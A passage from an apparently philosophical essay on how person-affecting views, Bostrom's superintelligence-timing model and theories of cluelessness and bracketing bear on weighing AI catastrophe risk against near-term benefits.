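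3. Suppose instead that you may create both. Then you may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 merely to add Amy's mediocre life.
4. If you may do neither, only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible. Adding an option that you must not choose has then made it wrong to create just Amy, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. Here, unlike in the story, the extra option gives a reason to switch. When both could exist at 10, Amy can complain about a life at 1, because she could have had 10, and Bobby can complain about a life at 10, because he could have had 100. Creating Bobby at 100 leaves nobody with a complaint. Frick also challenges the principle that an extra option can't affect how we should compare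 the others, as does Voorhoeve with his case of the spare room and the asylum seeker. So defenders of narrow views can probably accept this result. But they still have to accept that, with only two options, you may create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100.

The argument against wide views uses two levers. One creates Amy at 1. The other prevents Bobby, who would otherwise exist at 100.

1. If the levers are tied together, your only choice is between Amy and Bobby, so on a wide view it is wrong to pull them.
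2. It shouldn't matter whether the levers are tied, so it is also wrong to pull both, one after the other.
3. Pulling the lever that creates Amy is not wrong by itself.
4. So once you have created Amy, it is wrong to prevent Bobby.
5. Whether it is wrong to prevent Bobby doesn't depend on what you did earlier.
6. So it is wrong to prevent Bobby even if you never created Amy, which means that you have to create a happy person after all.

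A defender of a wide view can reject the premise that it doesn't matter whether the levers are tied. Before you start, you shouldn't plan to create only Amy, because you could create only Bobby instead. Once Amy exists, you can no longer create Bobby in her place, so you are free to create him or not. Thornley objects that pulling the levers together or separately makes no difference to Amy or Bobby. This objection is partly persuasive, because if tying the levers mattered, a government might be allowed to do with two laws what it may not do with one. But planning the two laws together to get that result would still be wrong.

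Another reply is that nobody needs a single theory of what is best for both existing and possible people. A parent who devotes most of their effort to humanity at large must still meet a minimum standard of care for their own children. Similarly, you might care mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway, and owe possible people only ordinary decency. It is careless to create Amy at 1 when you could just as easily have created Bobby at 100. If Amy and Bobby didn't know who would get which life, neither would want you to create only the person at 1. But someone who wants a child now doesn't have to wait fifteen years to have a happier one.

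People who give this reply often doubt that outcomes have any objective value to rank. Pummer's position doesn't depend on this doubt, because he makes no claim about the value of outcomes and denies that we have to do something just because it would make the world better. The reply fits ordinary thinking about parenthood well but is less useful to the government choosing rules for AI. If refusing the companies would place almost no burden on people alive now, decency presumably requires it, but the reply doesn't specify how large a burden would be too much.

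### Gaps and changed weights

Some of these views leave outcomes unranked, while others rank them but change how much some people count. If we set aside the earlier doubts about adding up harms to different people, they compare like this:

| View | Same people in both outcomes | Same number, but different people | Different numbers of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked |
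| One critical level | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked, but an extra life counts for less if the level is above zero |
| Critical range | Ranked | Ranked | Often unranked |
| Bader | Ranked | Ranked | Always unranked |
| Narrow necessitarianism | Ranked | Ranked, but extra happy lives count for nothing | Ranked, but extra happy lives count for nothing |
| Thornley's imprecise exchange rates | Sometimes unranked | Sometimes unranked | Sometimes unranked |
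| Pummer | Not meant to rank outcomes | Not meant to rank outcomes | Not meant to rank outcomes |

Critical ranges leave no gaps between populations of the same size because their totals contain the same number of *q*s, which cancel out. So they don't prevent us from ranking the two futures in the AI case if the same number of people live in each. Necessitarianism doesn't create gaps either, but it gives no weight to the difference between 60 and 90, because everyone born in 2200 is extra.

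When the number of births changes, the two approaches disagree in the other direction. Suppose an AI disaster kills a million people, lowering the lifetime welfare of each by 40, and as a result three million fewer people are born, each of whom would have had a welfare level of 60. On necessitarianism, the disaster is worse than no disaster by 40 million units. With a critical range from 20 to 80, the missing births add a loss of 120 million if *q* is 20, but count as a gain of 60 million if *q* is 80. Because that gain is larger than the loss from the deaths, the disaster is not worse than no disaster. If only one million fewer people were born, the gain could be at most 20 million, and the disaster would be worse on every value of *q*. So anyone who accepts a critical range needs to estimate the missing births before they can rank even a disaster that kills a million people.

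## What person-affecting views imply for AI catastrophe

If AI killed everyone, it would end eight billion lives and prevent all the lives that might have followed. The second loss could be far larger. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, supposes that 10¹⁶ people might live in the future if things go smoothly. A one-in-a-million chance of those lives amounts to ten billion expected lives, more than are alive today. Person-affecting views remove most or all of this second loss from the case against extinction, but they leave the eight billion deaths.

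Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position on which human extinction is, other things equal, neither better nor worse than survival. Other things might be equal if everyone alive chose to have no children and lived out their lives happily, but not if an AI system killed people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that the absence of future people is not part of what makes causing extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question an assumption behind those arguments. Even if Finneron-Burns and Frick are right, the killing would be no less wrong.

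Person-affecting views make the biggest difference to how much worse extinction is than a disaster that nearly causes it. Suppose one disaster kills 7.9 billion of the eight billion people alive, and another kills them all. If only the deaths count, the second is about 1.3 percent worse. If the survivors of the first would have had 10¹⁶ descendants, and those lives count fully, the second is more than a million times worse.

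### Paying to prevent the deaths

The deaths alone may justify a great deal of spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for things like road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they reason as follows:

1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together that is at least 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant.
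2. At least five in nine people would die in a global catastrophe, so the average American has about a 1 percent risk of dying in one this decade. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. The cut would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
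5. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion even if nobody else counts. Shulman and Thornley think cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

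The least well-supported number is the cut in risk, which rests on their judgement that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence. But the AI part of the package can be justified by a much smaller cut. They expect AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion. At their most cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1.5 in 100,000.

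The test assumes that small risks to different people add up. Each American's risk of death falls by only about one in 1,800, so someone who limits aggregation might still give priority to patients who are certain to die.

A longtermist could justify the same package, but Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should also build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters would not accept this. The cost-benefit test requires much less, but Shulman and Thornley expect it to reduce the risk of extinction almost as much. They would add refuges and similar projects only to the extent that people alive today are willing to pay for them.

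### A risky operation

A person-affecting view must also count what existing people could gain from advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, would be best for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

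In the simplest version of the model, the only choice is to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

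(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would rise to about 67 percent.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once safety research has made failure less likely, but about 2.5 percent of the present population would die each year in the meantime. If the risk of failure is now 50 percent, those who die waiting lose an even chance of a very long life, so a year's delay is about as bad as an extra 1.25 percentage points of risk. The first year's wait is worthwhile if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, which takes off five points, but not if it cuts the risk by a hundredth, which takes off only half a point.

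In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk is at most | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
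|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when the starting risk is very high or when progress is moderate, since a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and often pointless if it is very slow.

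Discounting future years makes the distant centuries worth less, so it usually favours waiting. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 69 percent in the first row falls to 37 percent, and someone facing a 50 percent risk should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the figure rises to 61 percent, and launching at once is best again. The result therefore depends heavily on two assumptions about which people can reasonably disagree.

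Giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and, on average, less time to wait. If superintelligence added only 20 years to everyone's life, a person with ten years left would gain from a launch if the risk of catastrophe were below 67 percent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if it were below 22 percent. Someone could reply that a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, so the child's interests should count for more. Bostrom thinks anyone who says this is confusing age with the poor health that usually comes with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

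Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish a delay before anyone can build the system from a pause between building it and using it widely. Researchers could learn most about its safety once they had the real system to test, so a pause then would be worth more than the same delay earlier. In many cases the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom's summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the system quickly and then taking time before using it widely.

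Bostrom does not recommend a policy. He leaves the impersonal perspective for later work and points out that nobody fully controls the timing. A badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into the military, or become a permanent ban. The best launch date could also be much later if medicine improved without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them no more than waiting less than ten years does now.

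### Whose preferences, and whose consent?

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these disclaimers let Bostrom promote a reckless policy and then deny having recommended it. This objection concerns how people will use the paper, and it could be fair even if every calculation is correct. Häggström also argues that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, because many of them care whether humanity continues and would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. Häggström offers no survey to show this, but it is hard to believe that most people would accept a risk anywhere near 97 percent.

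A person-affecting view can take these preferences into account, because the people who have them exist. A grandmother who wants humanity to continue may be worse off if she trades its future for her own long life, at least if getting what she wants is part of what makes her life go well. Bostrom considers people's concern for their children and their concern for their parents, and expects the two to roughly cancel out. But no obvious preference would offset a wish for humanity to survive.

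Häggström also asks for informed consent, at least from a solid majority of the world's population. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when an operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which Häggström admits might be too much, but the model includes no consent requirement at all.

### Killing 97 percent

In a note, Bostrom says that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the model treats two deals as equally good:

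- Everyone faces a 97 percent chance of dying now and a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years.
- 97 percent of people certainly die now, and the other 3 percent live another 1,400 years.

Both deals raise the average from 40 years to 42, so the model ranks both above doing nothing, though most people would find the second monstrous.

The objection is mainly about adding up life-years. It isn't about possible people, since everyone in the second deal already exists. Out of every 100 people, 97 lose 40 years each, or 3,880 in all, and three gain 1,360 each, or 4,080. The deal produces a net gain in life-years only because the survivors' extra centuries offset other people's deaths.

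Refusing to add across people isn't enough to reject the deal. If we compare one victim with one survivor and count only years, the survivor's gain of 1,360 still outweighs the victim's loss of 40. To side with the victim, we also have to think that losing all the life you have left is worse than missing centuries beyond a normal lifespan. Bostrom allows for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before, but at the rate he takes from health economics, the 97 percent limit falls only to about 93 percent. Giving no weight to anything after the next 100 years would lower it to 60 percent.

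Someone could accept the first deal and reject the second. In the first, people risk their own 40 years for their own 1,400, and nobody lives longer because someone else has died. The distinction is reasonable, but it is much more persuasive if people have agreed to take the risk. It is also harder to defend on an ex ante view if a lottery picks the survivors, because each person then has the same prospects in both deals.

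Possible people do matter when we ask which deal is worse. The monstrous second deal leaves 240 million survivors who could have children, while the first will probably leave nobody. So anyone who gives possible people even a little weight has a reason to think the first deal is worse, though fairness and other considerations may count the other way.

### What impersonal views put first

On an impersonal view, the long lives that drive Bostrom's results hardly matter compared with the future of humanity. Giving all eight billion people another 1,360 years would add about 10¹³ years of life. If 10¹⁶ future people would live 70 years each, lowering extinction risk by about 1.6 in 100,000 would be worth as much. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely. Delay could still be a mistake if it exposed humanity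 to other dangers that superintelligence would have prevented.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley appeal to the vast number of people who could exist and to the claim that an effect's moral importance doesn't depend on when it happens. Necessitarians, who count only the interests of people who will exist whatever we do, can accept the claim about timing. Carl Shulman argues in *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations* (2019) that if there could be enough such people in the future, their interests might outweigh everyone else's even on views like this. But few of our own descendants would be among them, because our actions soon change who is born.

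### Better lives and more lives

Most defenders of the procreation asymmetry have said little about risk. Thomas fills this gap with general principles that turn any choice under uncertainty into a choice under certainty. One of them implies that if we swap what a person would get on heads with what they would get on tails, under both options, this doesn't change what we should do.

Thomas applies these principles to a wide, hard view, which favours better future lives but not more of them at existing people's expense. To choose between two options on this view, we add up three things:

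1. the difference in expected welfare for people who will exist either way;
2. the difference in expected welfare for other people, up to the smaller of the two expected numbers;
3. the welfare of any extra people, but only if their lives would be bad.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. If it does, 100 billion people will later live at a welfare level of 60, and whatever we do now will change who they are. One policy would raise the chance of survival to 90 percent. This adds ten billion happy lives in expectation, but on this view those lives count for nothing, so the case for the policy rests on the existing people it would save. Another policy would leave the chance of survival at 80 percent but raise the welfare level to 61. This adds one unit of welfare for each of 80 billion expected people, which would justify a loss of up to ten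 units for every person alive today.

So someone who holds this view could care a great deal about the distant future and still see no reason to add more people to it. If the lives would be bad on average, extra survivors would count against the first policy. Thomas concludes that many views of this kind support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less severe. For AI, that could mean giving more weight to preventing a lasting tyranny, relative to preventing extinction, than an impersonal view would.

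### The price of ignoring the distant future

Critics of longtermism often reject it on ethical grounds alone, without asking how many people will live or how well we can help them. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, shows that such critics must hold that even a vast improvement in future lives cannot be better than a benefit to everyone alive today, if the improvement would change who is born and had at most a one-in-1,000 chance of happening.

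The argument begins without risk. In this small version, a dash means that the person never exists:

| World | Ada, alive now | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| B | 60 | – | – | 90 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 60 | – | – |

1. B and C each have two people at 90 and one at 60. If it doesn't matter who has which life, they are equally good.
2. A and C contain the same people. Ben is better off in C and nobody is worse off, so C is better than A.
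3. If "better than" is transitive, B is also better than A, although Ada, the only person alive now, is worse off in B.

Someone with a narrow person-affecting view will reject the first step and say that A is at least as good as B, because Ada exists in both and is better off in A. But suppose there is also a world D, with Ben at 90 and Dev and Fay at 60. B and D share only Dev, who is better off in B, so B is at least as good as D. D and A share only Ben, who is better off in D, so D is at least as good as A. By transitivity, all three worlds are equally good. Now suppose Cleo were at 90 in A instead of 60. This new world is better than A, so it is better than D too. Yet Ben is still better off in D, so by the same reasoning the new world can't be better than D.

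The critic can coherently reply that worlds with different people are not always comparable. But nearly every large AI policy changes who is born, so the critic might then be unable to rank most of those policies by their long-run effects.

Wilkinson next introduces risk by starting with a future that is certain to be great, then lowering its probability very slightly while making its lives vastly better. If this change is an improvement and we can repeat it, we eventually reach a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic future that is better than the certain benefit to people today. To avoid this conclusion, the critic has to say that at some point no improvement in those lives, however large, could make up for even the slightest fall in probability.

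That sounds absurd, but the argument requires extraordinarily good lives. Suppose a great life is at 90 and an okay one at 60. A one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic life, with an okay life otherwise, has a higher expected value than a certain great life only if the fantastic life is above 30,060. A critic may doubt that any life could be that good, but that is a doubt about what is possible, which goes beyond the purely ethical objection Wilkinson is testing.

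Wilkinson extends the results to futures that are larger as well as better by adding the principle that an extra person with an excellent life doesn't make a world worse. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can usually accept this principle. But all the worlds compared contain some future people, so the results don't directly show that survival is better than extinction.

They are a serious problem for anyone who wants to dismiss longtermism solely by appealing to a person-affecting view. Wilkinson thinks it is more promising to dispute the facts, such as whether we can do much to improve the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a defence of faster AI development, takes this approach and argues that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences.

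## When long-run effects cannot be weighed

Being unable to predict the distant future doesn't by itself justify ignoring it. Giving away bed nets has long-run effects too, and a donor who can't predict them may not know whether the nets make the world better overall. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. You are clueless about two options if you can't say, even in expectation, which has better total consequences.

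### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Delaying other people by even a few seconds is likely to change which children are born, and the effects don't fade, because they reach more people with each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If each of a million independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average imbalance is about 800 units. So, counting all the consequences, helping is about as likely to turn out worse than walking on as it is to turn out better.

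Greaves thinks this simple kind of cluelessness is harmless, because we can choose by expected value. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and we have no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other. The two possibilities cancel out in expectation, leaving only the benefit to the old lady.

James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favors any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because red is one of ten possible colors. Greaves thinks indifference is much less problematic than Lenman supposes. It seems safe in the tyrant case, where the two possibilities differ only in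 which act leads to which result.

In complex cases, we have specific reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them against each other. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives might increase the population, which could speed up technological progress but could also deplete resources or destabilize governments. These effects are not symmetrical, so we can't use the principle of indifference to conclude that they cancel out.

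### Many probabilities instead of one

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) models a clueless person's beliefs as the set of all probability functions that fit the evidence. Each function gives every outcome a precise probability. The paper compares options much as Sen does with a range of moral weights. One option is better than another if its expected value is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Two options are incomparable if each has the higher expected value on some function.

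In their version of Mogensen's case, the whole future counts as one beneficiary:

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the chance that resources run out is 30 percent after a gift to Make-A-Wish, and *p*, which is between 20 and 80 percent, after a gift to the malaria charity. Make-A-Wish has an expected total of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The malaria charity's expected total is 60 − 150*p*, which ranges from 30 down to −60. Counting only the effects on the two children, the malaria charity does nine units more good, but uncertainty about the future makes the totals incomparable.

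The paper's range of 30 to 80 percent doesn't quite work, because Make-A-Wish is then at least as good for the future on every function, so the options' effects on the future can be compared. Starting the range at 20 percent fixes this.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, argues that cluelessness extends to every choice an impartial altruist could make. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, summarize the argument roughly like this:

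1. To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, you need to expect A's total consequences to be better, in some broad sense. It isn't enough that A fits a good rule of thumb.
2. If we understand the consequences only coarsely, we shouldn't give them precise expected values or force ourselves to make a best guess.
3. We understand the consequences too coarsely to compare actions, whether we use formal models or informal arguments.
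4. So we have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other.

The third premise relies heavily on unawareness, which means we haven't thought of many of the possibilities that matter. Kollin and colleagues suggest putting these into one "catch-all" possibility. But there is no principled way to decide how likely it is, so they think the set of probability functions should be large.

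You could instead assume that the unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new possibility should change what we think about the others, so they would no longer cancel out. This objection is not very convincing. If you are about to toss a coin that might be biased, you expect the first few tosses to move your estimate of the chance of heads away from 50 percent, but you don't know in which direction, so 50 percent is still a sensible estimate now. DiGiovanni needs to show that we already have unbalanced evidence about the effects we are missing.

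Jim Buhler's essay *The Train to Arbitraryland* tests the third premise by starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe. It then adds realistic uncertainties and ways for an action to backfire, to find the point where comparisons stop being justified and become arbitrary. If some real choices fall before that point, the premise is too strong.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that nothing we do matters. DiGiovanni's own summary, also called *Cluelessness*, points out that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us.

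### Two versions of bracketing

Most people would still give to the malaria charity. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this with a theory they call bracketing, which bases choices on the effects we can compare and sets the others aside. There are two versions. Bottom-up bracketing starts with individuals:

1. For each beneficiary, ask whether the options are comparable.
2. Set aside everyone for whom they aren't.
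3. Add up the effects on everyone else, and choose the option with the higher expected total if the functions agree on which that is.

Top-down bracketing starts with groups:

1. Find every group of beneficiaries for whom the options' totals are comparable.
2. Keep only the groups that would lose this comparability if anyone else joined them.
3. Prefer an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

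In the donation case, the future's expected value is 5 if you give to Make-A-Wish and between −70 and 20 if you give to the malaria charity. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets the future aside and favors the malaria charity by 10 to 1. Top-down bracketing gives the same answer, because the two children are the only group left after the second step.

### When the versions disagree

Now suppose an event might happen with any probability from 0 to 1, whatever you choose, and three people's welfare depends on it:

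| Option | Kim | Lee | Max | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Kim is better off under A. Lee does better under A only if the event's probability is above two thirds, and Max only if it is below one third. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Lee and Max aside and choose A for Kim's sake, although B has the higher total whatever happens. That choice violates statewise dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. Under top-down bracketing, we choose B because the totals for all three people can be compared. Kollin and colleagues favor the top-down version because it agrees with a comparison of total consequences whenever one is possible.

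The pseudonymous essayist Impartial Partially (2026) defends the other version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. Kim has a reason to want A, while neither Lee nor Max has a settled reason to want either option. If our reasons to help come from individual people, we should compare the options for each person before combining everyone's prospects. Impartial Partially supports this with Shelly Kagan's example of an infinite line of people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level. Looking only at the overall pattern would miss this important improvement.

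The essay shared second place in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report a reply from Mogensen, one of the judges. Suppose we call whoever would have 20 units under B "Twiggy". A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the verdict seems to depend on how we pick out the people involved. A further problem is that if you learned the event's exact probability, whatever it was, you could compare the options for all three people, and bottom-up bracketing would choose B. Choosing A is strange when you know that any exact probability would change your mind.

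### Cycles

Both versions of bracketing can produce cycles. In this example, the event could again have any probability:

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The second person's prospects under B are incomparable with those under A or C. Under bracketing, only the first person counts in those two comparisons, so A ranks above B and B above C. But C is better than A for the second person by 8 to 10 units and worse for the first by only 2, so bracketing ranks C above A.

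Like defenders of limited aggregation, Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose rather than of what is better, and that a suitable rule can still select an option when all three are available at once. The harder objection is that someone with these preferences might pay to keep something they could keep for free. Suppose you have A and know that you will be offered B, and then C if you refuse B. You would take C over A at the end, so you would take B earlier to avoid C. Foreseeing this, and preferring A to B, you would pay a small fee now to cancel the offers and keep A, although you could keep A for free by refusing both.

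Kollin and colleagues propose first ruling out any plan with worse total consequences than another plan you could carry out, then applying bracketing to the rest. C is better in total than A, with or without the fee, so only B and C remain, and bracketing ranks B higher. You avoid the fee, but you also pass up the chance to pay it and keep A, which bracketing ranks above B when the two are compared directly. They are not sure this is the best solution, partly because it may undervalue gathering information that would change whom we set aside.

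### Would bracketing set aside AI deaths?

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favors near-term work, since we are usually more clueless about distant effects. Longtermists often reply that some events, such as human extinction, would make the distant future much easier to predict. But we might know that extinction would be bad without knowing whether a project makes it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for example, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a bioweapon.

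Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that this uncertainty is wide enough to defeat longtermism. They think no reasonable set would include even one function on which work to reduce AI risk saves only one life per $100,000. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified.

This dispute is about the far future, but many people expect AI to endanger people who are already alive. Suppose a funder can either give bed nets to a million people, cutting each person's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points, or pay for an AI safety project that changes everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe within 20 years. The nets save 2,000 lives in expectation. If we treat the future as one beneficiary and are clueless about it, both versions of bracketing give these results:

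| Project's effect on each living person's risk | Expected lives saved among the living | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cut of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | AI project |
| A cut of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 | 800 to 80,000 | Unranked |
| Anything from a rise of 1 in a million to a cut of 1 in 100,000 | −8,000 to 80,000 | Nets |

In the first row, bracketing sets aside future people but still counts the deaths of people alive today, and the AI project ranks higher. So bracketing doesn't favor global health over AI safety just because AI safety might also affect the distant future. The ranking depends on whether we can rule out that the project would backfire.

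In the last row, bottom-up bracketing sets aside nearly everyone alive. The million people who would get nets are clearly better off with them, but for everyone else it is unclear whether the project is better than nothing. Top-down bracketing considers larger groups, of up to 200 million people, but they all include the million recipients, and the nets are better for each group. So if the funder admits even one function on which the project does slight harm, the project's possible benefits to billions of people can drop out of the comparison. This is hard to accept when most of the range strongly favors the project.

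Bracketing might not favor the nets either if we consider future people individually rather than as a single beneficiary. Saving a child's life changes who is born later. Clifton points out that if never existing counts as zero welfare, each happy person who would exist only if we gave the nets is a reason to give them, and each happy person who would exist only if we didn't is a reason not to. We may then be clueless about which reasons outweigh the others. DiGiovanni also doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will tell us what to do.

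Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of people. If a region might contain one happy person or another, and we can't tell which choice is better for that region, we can set it aside. But regions don't seem to matter morally the way people do. *Impartial Partially* favors keeping people as the basic unit and accepting that some choices have no answer.

In the discussion below Impartial Partially's essay, Toby Crisford raises a different objection. In the example, eating a tasty snack leaves broken glass in the ground, which will probably injure someone in 100 years. It also has large long-run effects that you can't weigh and that might help or harm the victim. Under bracketing, it seems you should set the victim aside and enjoy the snack. Impartial Partially replies that we may not be clueless about the victim's life as a whole, and that there are other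 moral reasons not to leave glass where it will cut someone. Both replies are reasonable, but the second relies on something other than comparing consequences.

### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni also applies bracketing to uncertainty about morality itself. Suppose you give 90 percent of the weight to an impartial view on which it's unclear whether lying to an AI regulator would make the world better, and 10 percent to a view that forbids lying. If you average the two, the first view's range of possible values can be so wide that the second doesn't affect the conclusion. Bracketing sets the first view aside, so you shouldn't lie.

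This is a sensible way to stop cluelessness about the distant future from making every act permissible. DiGiovanni prefers the top-down version here too, but Impartial Partially objects that it can count a view that gives no verdict on a choice if combining that view with others produces one. The result can also depend on how we count views, for instance whether valuing both honesty and loyalty is one view or two.

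### The case for a single best guess

A funder could avoid all these problems by using one probability function, a best guess, and choosing the option with the highest expected value. This would rank every pair of options without cycles. The limits of a set of probability functions can be as arbitrary as those of a range of moral weights, so the usual objection to a single function, that the choice is arbitrary, can apply to sets too. In the last row of the table, bracketing would no longer choose the nets if the worst estimate changed from a slight harm to a slight benefit, but nobody could defend such a precise limit.

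In the discussion of the competition's announcement, the commenter Arepo argues that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions and that the short and long term do not differ in principle. DiGiovanni replies that picking one number over many others for no reason is still arbitrary. The short and long term also differ in feedback, because weather forecasters soon find out how well they did, but nobody can check how a donation affects the next thousand years. Arepo's argument is therefore stronger for deaths caused by AI in the next few years than for effects in the distant future.

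Elliott Thornley won the competition with an argument that may lead even people who use sets of probabilities to choose almost as if they had a single best guess. Suppose safeguard X saves 100 lives if an uncertain claim about AI is true, Y saves 100 if it is false, and Z saves 40 either way. The claim could have any probability. Z is never the best option, because at every probability X or Y saves at least 50 lives in expectation. But neither X nor Y beats Z at every probability, so comparing the options in pairs doesn't rule Z out. Tossing a coin between X and Y does beat Z at every probability, because it always saves 50 lives in expectation. Thornley suggests avoiding options like Z and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one probability function in the set.

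Clifton, who was also a judge, finds the argument neat but thinks that being best on one function is only weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favors leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton doubts that we can identify such options in practice. Clifton also doubts that people who use sets of probabilities have to prefer the coin toss, because once the coin lands, they will have an option they don't prefer to Z.

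Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposes a compromise that measures how strongly the evidence favors an option. One of Vinding's formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half the width of each range. If we count only living people, the last row of the table gives

(36,000 − 2,000) / 44,000 ≈ 0.77

in favor of the AI project, the opposite of what bracketing recommends. Mogensen thinks Vinding's worry that one outlying function can change the whole verdict deserves to be taken seriously. Clifton answers that the limits of our ranges are so vague that we may not be able to calculate even a degree of support.

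The competition drew 76 essays, but the judges withheld the prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer because no essay had significantly changed their minds. All three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had written in defense of cluelessness or bracketing, so their decision is weak evidence that the critics failed.

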